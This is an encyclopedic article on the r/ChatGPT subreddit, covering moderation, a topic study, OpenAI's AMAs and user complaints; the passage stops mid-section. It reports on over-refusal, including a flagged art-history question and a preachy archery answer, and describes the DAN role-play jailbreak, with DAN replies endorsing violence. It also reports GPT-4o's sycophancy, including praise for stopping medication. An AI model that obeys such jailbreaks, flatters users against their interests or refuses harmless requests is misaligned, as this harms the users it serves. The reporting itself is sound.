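# r/ChatGPT: the Reddit forum where users react to OpenAI's models

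## How r/ChatGPT works, who posts there and who reads it

r/ChatGPT is a public forum on the website Reddit for people who use ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The forum opened the next day. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, the first long-run study of it, analysed 137,154 posts from its first three years. By June 2026 it had 11.8 million members, according to The Hive Index's *12 Online Communities for GPT*, an entry in a directory of online groups. OpenAI does not run the forum, though its staff have answered questions there and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has owned a sizeable piece of Reddit.

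Reddit consists of many forums, called subreddits, each with its own topic and rules. Volunteer moderators enforce those rules on top of Reddit's site-wide policy (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*). Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, largely decides what other people see. High-scoring posts move up the page, while low-scoring comments stay collapsed until someone clicks on them. A casual visitor to r/ChatGPT therefore sees what earlier visitors liked, except for anything the moderators removed. The score doesn't show how divided voters were, since a post with 500 upvotes and 480 downvotes has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

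r/ChatGPT is much larger than any other Reddit community about AI in the same directory. r/OpenAI, which is also unofficial despite its name, had 2.8 million members, according to The Hive Index's *2 OpenAI forum communities*. r/ArtificialInteligence (sic) had 2.0 million and r/GPT3 had 1.4 million. Narrower offshoots such as r/ChatGPTPromptGenius and r/ChatGPTPro had well under a million each. These figures include people who stopped reading long ago and leave out people who read without joining.

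### Rules and moderators

In early 2025, the front page of r/ChatGPT listed six rules. The first asked for good faith and forbade presenting misinformation as fact. Another let moderators remove posts "entirely without value or effort", though a low-effort post could stay if it had already started an interesting discussion by the time a moderator found it. Moderators removed posts asking whether ChatGPT was down regardless, because a pinned list of common questions covered them. Posts had to concern ChatGPT or language models and could not exist only to advertise one rival service. Users could post political text that ChatGPT wrote and argue about the politics of AI, but not about politics in general. Moderators removed sexual content and could ban repeat offenders. AI art had to be unusual, and moderators encouraged posts that discussed the technique behind it.

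A few examples give some idea of what people ordinarily post under those rules. One user posted ChatGPT's plan for a Canadian response to American tariffs, which the politics rule permits because a chatbot wrote it. Another asked whether DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, had stopped working for everyone. A third gave two OpenAI models a riddle about four hidden switches and reported which one admitted its mistakes more readily. A fantasy novelist thought the newer models missed subtext that an older one caught. A laid-off developer advertised an email tool, and moderators had apparently left the post up.

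The moderators of r/ChatGPT describe the forum as "Not affiliated with OpenAI". OpenAI has a separate developer forum with about a million members and six moderators, according to *Complete and Ongoing History of the OpenAI Developer Community*. Those moderators' tasks include separating genuine bugs from requests for support. r/ChatGPT's rules don't require its volunteer moderators to do that sorting for OpenAI, and complaints there remain ordinary posts with a score.

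r/ChatGPT's moderators are also in an odd position among their peers. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed fifteen moderators of other subreddits about the arrival of AI-generated text, which those moderators had to learn to detect and decide what to do about. On r/ChatGPT machine-written text is the subject of the forum, so the rules there deal with effort and relevance. Such decisions leave traces in the record. Posts in which users shared projects they had built fell from 4.2% of the total in January 2023 to 1.7% in November 2025, and Dai and colleagues put this down partly to a change of forum policy in mid-2024. Anyone who read that decline as a loss of interest in building things would be partly measuring the moderators.

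### How the Berkeley study counted topics

Dai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected posts dated 1 December 2022 to 30 November 2025 from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, and from Reddit's own data interface. They left out posts that users had deleted or moderators had removed, the moderators' own posts, posts marked as closed to indexing by robots, and anything with fewer than ten words (title included) or fewer than two comments. That left 137,154 posts by 89,346 users. The filters remove spam, but they also exclude a screenshot with a six-word title, however many people saw it. Much of the arguing happens in the comments, which the study only counts.

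The team next wanted to find out what the posts were about without choosing the topics beforehand. They ran each post through an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that has to rebuild each list from a few ingredients called features. It had 128 features and could use only four for any one post. Because of this limit, the network can rebuild the lists well only if its features recur across many posts, and these features often match topics a person would recognise, such as login problems or songwriting. Posts with higher scores or more comments counted for more in training, so a long argument had an influence even if its upvotes and downvotes cancelled out.

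The team then used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to generate three descriptions of each feature, and kept the best one. They set aside 42 features, including 28 about images, video or product releases and others that were too generic or too rare. They used the same model to check three times whether each post fitted each of the remaining 86 descriptions, and took the majority answer. A topic's share on a given day is the fraction of that day's posts with its label, averaged over 30 days.

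As a check, the team also looked for topics with two older statistical methods, k-means clustering and principal component analysis. K-means reproduced 83 of the 128 features one for one, and principal component analysis reproduced 76. Most of the others turned up split or merged. These results suggest that the topics are probably not an accident of the autoencoder. But all three methods started from the same embeddings, so the check would not catch a fault in the embeddings or in the language model's labelling. Because the team dropped the image and video features, the study provides little information about AI art, which has its own rule on the forum.

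To see whether a topic's share moved with OpenAI's releases, Dai and colleagues fitted a line that may bend only on certain dates:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σⱼ γⱼ · max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here λ(t) is the topic's fitted share on day t, β₀ is its starting level, τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is the change in slope from that date onwards. The team used twelve releases, from the programming interface for ChatGPT in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamplings of the posts and accepted a change in slope only if it appeared in at least half of them. They also tested whether each topic's share had changed by more than 10% over the whole period, correcting for the false positives expected when testing 86 topics.

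The method's weak point is its list of dates. If a newspaper story or a new moderation rule changed what people posted, the method would either miss the change or attribute it to a nearby release. Dai and colleagues make no formal causal claim, and a bend at a release date is best treated as a reason to read the posts.

### Who posts

The median day in the study had 107 posts, a small number for a forum with millions of members. The daily count fluctuated and jumped when GPT-5 came out, but it did not grow with the membership. The number of people who wrote the posts, 89,346, is equal to less than 1% of the forum's 2026 membership. Nearly everyone else who uses r/ChatGPT reads, votes or comments.

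The median poster on r/ChatGPT posted once in three years of data, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times. Throughout that period, about half of each day's posts came from people posting for the first time, though some of them may have been longtime commenters. The forum therefore can't be dismissed as mostly the work of a few regulars. But because the posters keep changing, it is impossible to tell from the counts whether a shift in topics means that people changed their minds or that different people started posting.

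The people who use r/ChatGPT don't closely resemble ChatGPT's users in general. Reddit's users are younger, more male, whiter and better educated than the population, and Dai and colleagues call those who post on r/ChatGPT a "highly-imperfect proxy" for everyone who uses the chatbot. People who post also have something to report. The Decoder, a news site about AI, made a similar point about r/OpenAI, describing its users as engaged and technically minded, while most people with ChatGPT never touch the model settings. r/ChatGPT is bigger and probably more mixed, but a person who asks the chatbot for a recipe twice a month has little reason to write on either forum. Posts on r/ChatGPT can show that a problem exists and roughly when people began to talk about it, but not what fraction of ChatGPT's users have it.

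### ChatGPT becomes ordinary

Within those limits, the Berkeley study shows ChatGPT changing from a novelty into an everyday product. Dai and colleagues call this "domestication", a term from the sociology of technology for how an unfamiliar device becomes part of daily life. All the changes below passed their test for a shift over the whole period.

| Topic | Share of posts, January 2023 | Share of posts, November 2025 |
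|---|---|---|
| Predictions about future development | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| How language models represent knowledge | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Mentions of Google or its search | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Organising or searching old chats | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| Memory features and saved data | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Privacy concerns | 0.8% | 2.6% |

Early posters wanted to know what the thing was and where it was heading. Later ones wanted to find a conversation they had had in March. Requests for help changed in the same direction. In January 2023, 61% of them asked how to use ChatGPT or sought guidance, and by November 2025 that was down to 26%, while reports that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. People had acquired expectations, and so could be disappointed. (Memory is a less tidy example than it looks. ChatGPT gained a memory feature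 only in April 2024, so part of that rise reflects a new thing to complain about.)

The smaller share of posts about programming doesn't show that people stopped programming with ChatGPT, and use of the product kept growing throughout. People post about what is new to them or what they feel strongly about, and someone who has used ChatGPT for code every working day for two years has nothing new to report. Programmers may also have moved to more specialised subreddits. Another possibility is that posts on other subjects increased. If 5 posts in 100 are about programming and 100 more arrive on other subjects, the share halves to 2.5% even if no programmer leaves. Dai and colleagues thought this was an unlikely explanation of their results, because the total number of posts did not move in step with the topics that changed. Growth in a topic doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more users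 either, and this applies to the posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot that became prominent after May 2024.

### How posts reach OpenAI and the press

OpenAI employees often talk to users online, and since October 2024 the company has done so on Reddit in a more organised way. The usual form is the AMA ("ask me anything"), a thread in which named guests answer users' questions for an hour or so. r/ChatGPT hosted the first with the company's leadership, on 31 October 2024. Altman and four senior colleagues took part, and the opening post, in the translation by Martin, in *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, presented the session as marking OpenAI's launch on Reddit. Martin counted about sixty questions that got an answer. Later sessions moved around:

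| Date | Subject | Host |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search, the o1 models, future plans | r/ChatGPT |
| January 2025 | o3-mini, a small reasoning model | r/OpenAI |
| April 2025 | Model behaviour | r/ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | r/ChatGPT |
| 9 October 2025 | Products from DevDay, OpenAI's developer event | r/OpenAI |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | r/OpenAI |

*Reddit AMA with OpenAI’s Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*, a notice on the company's developer forum, gives the address of the January thread, and PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches GPT-5 Pro, AgentKit, and Sora 2 at DevDay* traces the October one to r/OpenAI. OpenAI also listed a Reddit session with the team behind Codex, its coding agent, for 17 September 2025. The team responsible for its API, the interface for developers, had taken questions on the company's own forum in December 2024. Which forum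 hosts a thread matters for judging influence, because press reports tend to say only "Reddit", and readers can easily credit a protest on r/OpenAI to the larger r/ChatGPT.

An AMA gets some users a direct answer, but the company chooses which questions to take. In the first session, the answers covered topics from product plans to therapy. OpenAI said it would not release a model called GPT-5 that year, according to the summary in *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024). Shopifreaks' *Highlights from OpenAI’s Ask Me Anything on Reddit* (2024) records Altman's reply that ChatGPT was "obviously not a therapist" but that many people got value from talking over their problems with it. The GPT-5.1 session went worse. The Decoder counted over 1,300 downvotes and more than 1,200 comments within hours, and staff answered only a small fraction of the comments.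 Reddit's voting system moves popular complaints to the top but can also hide the replies to them, and OpenAI said some of its replies might be hidden because users had downvoted them so heavily.

Posts also reach OpenAI through an agreement that it and Reddit announced on 16 May 2024. According to OpenAI (2024), the company gets real-time access to Reddit content through Reddit's data interface and can show it in ChatGPT. Reddit can build features for users and moderators on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI becomes an advertising partner. Fortune (2024) reported that the deal also covers training. A complaint about ChatGPT may therefore be used to train a later version, though the agreement covers Reddit as a whole and doesn't single out any forum. Using a complaint for training also doesn't mean that anyone who can act on it will read it.

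Altman had ties to both companies in that deal. Robison (2024), in *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners*, reported from Reddit's stock-market filing that February that Altman was the company's third-largest shareholder, with an 8.7% stake that might be worth $435 million. Entities affiliated with Altman held the shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Listed as Major Reddit Shareholder in IPO Filing* (2024), and he had briefly been Reddit's interim chief executive in 2014. OpenAI disclosed his stake when it announced the agreement, and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal. Altman's position was a conflict of interest in dealings between the two companies, but it does not amount to control of r/ChatGPT, since the announced terms give OpenAI no say over what volunteer moderators remove.

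The last way the forum reaches readers is through reporters, who find executives easier to quote than users. Windows Central and NDTV's *Here's What OpenAI's Sam Altman Has To Say About New Innovations* (2024) both built stories on the October 2024 session. The programmer Simon Willison reposted Altman's admission in the January 2025 session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing model weights, the files that let others run a model themselves. Willison (2025) credits the quote to "a Reddit AMA". Reporters quote ordinary posters more anonymously. In a live blog before another question session with Altman, Tom's Guide quoted "one Reddit user" who said ChatGPT got about 70% of the way through a set of instructions and then made a mistake. The site added similar reports from OpenAI's own forum and, from these few complaints, raised the question for the company of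 whether the cause was a bug, a lack of capacity or something deeper in the model. It did not indicate how many users shared the complaints.

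## Jailbreak prompts and complaints about refusals

In February 2023, reporters wrote about people on r/ChatGPT who were trying to make the chatbot break its rules. ChatGPT refuses some requests, usually because of OpenAI's content policy. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model ignore its content rules. In the best-known early jailbreak, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), users asked the model to play a character without those rules.

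### Where DAN came from

In *Breaking ChatGPT*, Getahun (2023) interviewed u/walkerspider, an electrical engineering student, describing him as the originator of the DAN jailbreak prompt. Walkerspider had seen many r/ChatGPT users deliberately making "evil" versions of the chatbot and wanted a neutral one. He tested his prompt for about an hour and a half and posted it in December 2022. He objected that OpenAI's restrictions "were also limiting content that probably shouldn't have been restricted".

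*ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, credits u/Seabout, who posted a guide on 15 December. But the guide's title, "The Human version of DAN", suggests that another version already existed. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Jailbroken To Be More Reckless*, which excerpts a report by the games site Kotaku, names walkerspider instead and includes a reply in which DAN gives the date as 14 December. Kotaku treated that date as the chatbot's invention, so it is weak evidence by itself, but together with Seabout's title it makes walkerspider the more likely originator.

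Other users then numbered their revisions. Version 2.0 appeared on 16 December, 3.0 on 9 January, 5.0 on 4 February and 6.0 by 7 February. According to Know Your Meme, later versions took a harsher tone towards the chatbot. Some of DAN's replies were comic, such as its claim to have access to human thoughts, but others discussed the "context" of Hitler's atrocities and endorsed violence and discrimination.

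The people who wrote these versions had different motives. Walkerspider objected to the rules, while u/SessionGloomy, who wrote version 5.0, told Getahun it was fun to see whether the filters could be bypassed and how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. Fortune (2023) profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who treated each refusal as a puzzle and wrote many jailbreaks. The DAN makers Getahun interviewed generally agreed that some filters should exist. David Blunk, who wrote version 3.0, thought OpenAI was right to take responsibility for its model but had made it "too restrictive".

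### From a post to a patch and back

The DAN prompt went through the same cycle several times. A user shared a version on r/ChatGPT, and votes and comments brought it to more people, some of whom wrote their own versions. It then spread beyond the forum. The day after version 5.0 appeared, Justine Moore posted about it on Twitter and got almost 7,300 likes within a day. Kotaku and Insider published reports within about a week. As OpenAI kept changing the model, some prompts stopped working and users revised them.

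There is less evidence for OpenAI's part in this than for the rest. Willison (2023) quotes a March 2023 report by MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times since November and was using adversarial training against jailbreaks. In adversarial training, one chatbot writes text meant to make another misbehave, and researchers add the successful attacks to the training data in the hope that the model learns to ignore them. This account covers jailbreaks in general and doesn't mention DAN.

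OpenAI seems to have said very little about DAN at the time. The company did not immediately respond when Insider asked for comment. On 6 February, posters on r/ChatGPT wondered whether OpenAI was training the model to stop responding to the name "DAN". Know Your Meme's entry dates an OpenAI crackdown to around 9 January, but its references are all Reddit and Twitter posts. On Slashdot, one commenter tried an early version and got a refusal, and another guessed that OpenAI was patching the model about every eight hours. The refusal is an observation rather than a guess, but a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another attempt. OpenAI very probably trained against prompts like DAN, since they were public and easy to collect, but none of this evidence is good enough to date a particular fix.

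People who followed the cycle also disagreed about how well it worked. Sean McGregor, the founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that jailbreakers were helping OpenAI build its guardrails by supplying examples. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in testing AI systems, was more critical, describing to Fortune (2023) a "scattershot approach" in which a problem goes viral on Twitter and whether it gets fixed depends on how egregious it is or how influential the person who found it is. If she was right, a jailbreak with a high score on r/ChatGPT was more likely to be fixed than an equally serious one that nobody upvoted.

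### Jailbreaks fade from the forum

In March 2024, videos of people flirting with a spoken version of the DAN character spread on TikTok. On r/ChatGPT, however, jailbreaking was becoming a minor topic, according to the Berkeley study's figures.

| Topic | Early share of posts | Share in November 2025 | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts or techniques | 3.8% (March 2023) | 0.4% | Down |
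| DAN and other personas | 2.0% (March 2023) | 0.3% | None |
| Censorship or content policy | 5.9% (January 2023) | 5.4% | None |
| Complaints about getting direct or unfiltered answers | 1.7% (January 2023) | 2.8% | None |
| Sexual or other "not safe for work" content | 1.6% (January 2023) | 1.9% | None |

At the median of 107 posts a day, the November 2025 shares would mean about six posts a day on censorship or content policy, and one on jailbreak techniques every two or three days. The fall in DAN posts did not pass the test for a trend, although it looks steep. This may be because the straight-line method is poorly suited to brief surges, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Both jailbreak rows start from a peak in March 2023, so they show a larger fall than they would if measured from an average month of that year.

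The first and last censorship figures are close, but the line fitted between them falls by about 40%, and the monthly shares vary too much to distinguish that fall from no change. Dai and colleagues observe that topics in this group often peaked in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so complaints about censorship may well have subsided for a while and then returned.

People stopped posting jailbreaks, perhaps because OpenAI closed the easy ones, the joke wore off, or the enthusiasts moved to other forums. Some may also have switched to open-source models. Blunk predicted in 2023 that these would come without restrictions, and people don't need a jailbreak for an unrestricted model. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. But they show that complaints about refusals continued after the jailbreak posts stopped, which suggests that annoyance at being refused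 was largely separate from the wish to get around the rules as a game.

### The dispute over refusals

Complaints about refusals are most persuasive when the request was harmless. In OpenAI's question session on r/ChatGPT the day after GPT-5's release, one user described a conversation about the painter Paul Gauguin. ChatGPT's reply had disappeared after a filter flagged it, apparently because of Gauguin's sexual conduct, and the filter then flagged the user's request for clarification. According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, Altman agreed that OpenAI should do better but called it "a legit hard thing", because "the lines are often really quite blurry sometimes". He wanted to allow "very wide latitude" and added that people should not get banned for learning.

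OpenAI later published its own example in *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, a March 2026 release note, in which a user wants help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. The older model, GPT-5.2 Instant, opens with a long preamble about the help it can't give, since such calculations could make a weapon more effective. The newer model's reply includes questions about the bow and arrow and starts on the physics. OpenAI conceded that the older model sometimes refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded "preachy".

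The older model's caution had some basis, since arrows can injure people. A model has only the text of a conversation, and a novelist, a physics student and someone with a grudge can all type the same question. If OpenAI makes the model more cautious, it annoys the novelist and the student, but a less cautious model will sometimes help the person with the grudge. The company's early limits were meant to keep ChatGPT from assisting crimes or producing hate speech. By 2025 it also had to consider users in distress. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) counted at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, including the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California.

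r/ChatGPT is a lopsided source on this question. Someone whose art history question gets flagged knows it and can post a screenshot, whereas a person who was better off for a refusal seldom knows it and has no reason to post. The forum can therefore supply OpenAI with many examples of excessive caution and hardly any of the opposite mistake. Still, the stakes for users probably rose over time. Posts about medical conditions or diagnoses went from 0.4% of the total in January 2023 to 1.4% in November 2025, and on such subjects an overcautious reply can be a real loss.

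### The safety router

In autumn 2025 the dispute shifted from ChatGPT's refusals to which model was answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that the company would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. The mechanism became known as the safety router. GPT-5 already had an autoswitcher, which chose between a fast model and a slower one for each prompt, but the safety router could also override the user's choice of model.

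Many users learned of the safety router only when it acted on their own chats. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's critical account, dates the discovery to 27 September, when a post on X reported that ChatGPT was passing prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI was testing the router on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it switched models for single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had earlier said the measure was for "acute distress", a much narrower category.

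Subscribers had no way to turn the router off. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reported that many experts and users welcomed the new safety features, while critics accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. OpenAI gave itself 120 days to improve the system.

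Users were still angry in November, and this caused most of the downvotes in the GPT-5.1 session on r/OpenAI. They reported choosing GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and getting answers from a different model. They said the triggers included venting about work, mild romantic language and fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Neurodivergent users, some of whom relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, described more blocked content and overcautious replies to neutral statements. Several people wanted paying customers to be able to turn this off. OpenAI replied that it had "a lot of feedback to work on" and would get right to it.

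Those downvotes are good evidence that a committed group of users was furious, but they don't show how everyone else felt. The Decoder noted that OpenAI built the router for the broader public, not for the enthusiasts on r/OpenAI. That public includes the people in distress whom the router was supposed to help, who were unlikely to thank the company for it at a product launch.

### The promise to adults

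In October 2025, a month before that session, Altman announced on X that OpenAI would loosen ChatGPT's rules for adults. From December, verified adults would be able to generate erotica, under the principle "treat adult users like adults". Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that OpenAI was under scrutiny at the time for the chatbot's effects on its users. Altman then insisted that erotica was "just one example" of a broader change and that OpenAI was not trying to be "the world's moral police", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Pushes Back on Moral Policing as ChatGPT Prepares Adult Mode*.

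OpenAI delayed what people came to call adult mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then put it on hold indefinitely in March. The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. According to the same report, advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments, and some investors saw little profit in the idea. It also put the error rate of the system for estimating users' ages at about 10%, although that figure doesn't show how many children the system mistook for adults. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research first, and TechSpot reported that the company was refocusing on other products.

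The broader change partly happened. GPT-5.3 Instant, released three weeks before the news about adult mode, was supposed to refuse and moralise less, which OpenAI attributed to user feedback. Users of r/ChatGPT had been asking for this, but OpenAI did not say where the feedback came from, so it is unclear whether the forum influenced the change.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, violence and explicit sexual content. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) took this as an admission that the company could make the adult version safer and chose not to, which is roughly the reverse of the usual complaint on r/ChatGPT. Adults who wanted fewer limits were still waiting in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)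 reported that adult mode had no launch date and that the existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica.

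## Complaints that the model had become worse or too flattering

Three waves of complaints about ChatGPT's answers grew large enough for OpenAI to reply in public. In mid-2023 users thought that GPT-4, then the company's newest model, had become dumber, which OpenAI denied. Late that year they called it lazy, and OpenAI partly admitted the change. In April 2025 they complained that the later GPT-4o flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI undid the change.

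### "ChatGPT got dumber"

By July 2023, according to VentureBeat, people on r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI had been reporting worse answers for several months. Similar complaints had appeared on OpenAI's developer forum. One subscriber wrote that GPT-4 had gone "from being a great assistant sous-chef to dishwasher". Another user, quoted in Futurism's *Touching Grass*, compared it to a Ferrari that had turned into an old pickup truck. Readers can't test a comparison like that because it doesn't include the prompt or the model's earlier and later answers.

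In June, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI said that the models in the API did not change without notice. Willison (2023) noted that this did not cover ChatGPT itself, which he suspected OpenAI updated much more often. Business Insider then reported that GPT-4 had become "lazier and dumber", and on 13 July Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of product, denied it. He wrote on Twitter that each new version was smarter than the last, and hypothesized that heavier use made people notice faults they had missed before. He asked for examples. When one user showed GPT-4 getting an answer right only on the second attempt, he called it a bug, according to The Decoder.

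Within a week, a study seemed to prove him wrong. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 by giving both versions of each model the same prompts. OpenAI had kept these versions available as fixed snapshots. In one test, the model had to think step by step and say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Another test used 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site, and sent the model's output straight to the site's automatic judge. An expanded version of the paper added more tests.

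| Test of GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers identified as prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Programs that passed exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed once the team removed extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Questions from a US medical exam answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |
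| The same questions with a popular jailbreak added | 78% | 31% |

Confino (2023) reported the result in the first row in Fortune, writing that ChatGPT's score on a simple maths problem had fallen from 98% to 2%. GPT-3.5's score on the same test rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, which is odd if OpenAI was making its models worse to save money, as a popular rumour claimed.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found the explanation in the test itself. All 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model that always says "prime" scores 100% on such a test, and one that always says "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can test for primes. To see this in general, let p be the share of primes in the test, a the share of those primes that the model calls prime, and b the share of the other numbers that it also calls prime:

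accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

If every number on the test is prime, the model's accuracy is simply how often it answers "prime". A model that can't distinguish primes from other numbers answers "prime" equally often for both, so it scores 50% on a test with half of each, however often it answers "prime".

The earlier test had left out composite numbers, so Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 of them, each the product of two primes, with no small factors that would give the answer away. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The March version's longer answers looked like reasoning, but it usually listed the possible divisors and gave an answer without dividing by any of them. GPT-4 had switched from one guess to the other, and all four versions tested were about equally bad at the task.

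This criticism rests on the difference between a model's capabilities and its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities mostly from pre-training, which takes months and which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it changes how the model responds to a given prompt. The programming results fit this account well. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the judge rejected the code because of them. With the marks removed, the June version solved more problems than the March version. But it still hadn't followed the instruction to produce only code, which is a nuisance for anyone whose software runs the output automatically.

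The study gives good support to users who said that GPT-4 had changed, but very little to those who said it had lost ability. GPT-4's average reply to a sensitive question shrank from over 600 characters to about 140, because it refused more often and explained less. The jailbreak result is also better evidence than users' guesses about DAN that OpenAI was making jailbreaks harder. Welinder's hypothesis may also be true, since people can notice old faults and new behavior at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested fixed snapshots, so their results can't settle what any particular person saw in ChatGPT.

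That July, OpenAI acknowledged that the June version did worse on some tasks, though better on most measures, and it let developers choose a specific version, as DailyAI reported. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this only eased the problem, since OpenAI kept old versions for just a few months. They added that frustrated users would take little comfort from hearing that the model still had the ability but needed a different prompt.

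### "Lazy" GPT-4

The complaints of late 2023 were easier to check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, users said that GPT-4 gave incomplete answers, especially when they asked for code. One user on X, quoted by Digital Trends, asked for a table and got only the first three lines. Others had to split a task into several prompts. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* noted that this was especially annoying for subscribers, who were limited to 50 messages every three hours.

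On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had heard the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It said that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. One user asked how a model's behaviour could change if nobody had changed anything. In a follow-up reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said it didn't mean that the model had changed itself. It said that perhaps only some prompts gave worse results, and that customers and employees could take a long time to notice.

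That answer does not rule out a fault that OpenAI introduced on or before 11 November. The obvious candidate was GPT-4 Turbo, a new version announced on 6 November, but OpenAI did not confirm that it was the cause. The user with the three-line table blamed excessive safety training. SlashGear reported that encouragement or the promise of a reward could make the chatbot work properly again. If true, this suggests that the chatbot still had the ability but was behaving differently.

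In January 2024, OpenAI released an updated preview of GPT-4 Turbo that was supposed to leave fewer tasks unfinished. Altman said in early February that the model "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). The users were probably right this time. OpenAI never named a cause, but it had flatly denied the complaints in July 2023, so the fact that it accepted these and released a fix is some evidence that they were valid.

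### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Probably that weekend, someone on the company's developer forum started a thread called *What Is Wrong With GPT4o?* and listed top-ranking Reddit posts from the previous 12 hours. One user wrote that the model had accepted them as a prophet sent by God within six messages, and called this dangerous. Another said it agreed with everything, and a third asked whether ChatGPT was "love bombing" its users.

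The flattery users complained about is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth or their interests. When a Reddit user announced a plan to stop taking medication, the chatbot answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honor your journey", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, highlighted a Reddit post about a business idea for literal "shit on a stick". GPT-4o called the idea genius, and the user reported that it recommended investing $30,000.

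Some of these users were obviously testing the model, but an approving reply to a plan to stop medication is a bad reply whether or not the plan is real. However, a screenshot can leave out earlier messages that pushed the model towards its answer. One participant in the developer thread made this point in GPT-4o's defence, using posts written by ChatGPT that presented the flattery as an upgrade. Other participants asked for the spam to stop.

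By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about a day. The company's first explanation, dated 29 April and excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison called this "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second explanation, which OpenAI published on 2 May.

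### How approval became flattery

That second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains an update. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and each has its own weight. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

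Changing the weights of the signals used to train a model can favor flattery, even if the signals themselves stay the same and nobody tells the model to flatter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have 10%, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

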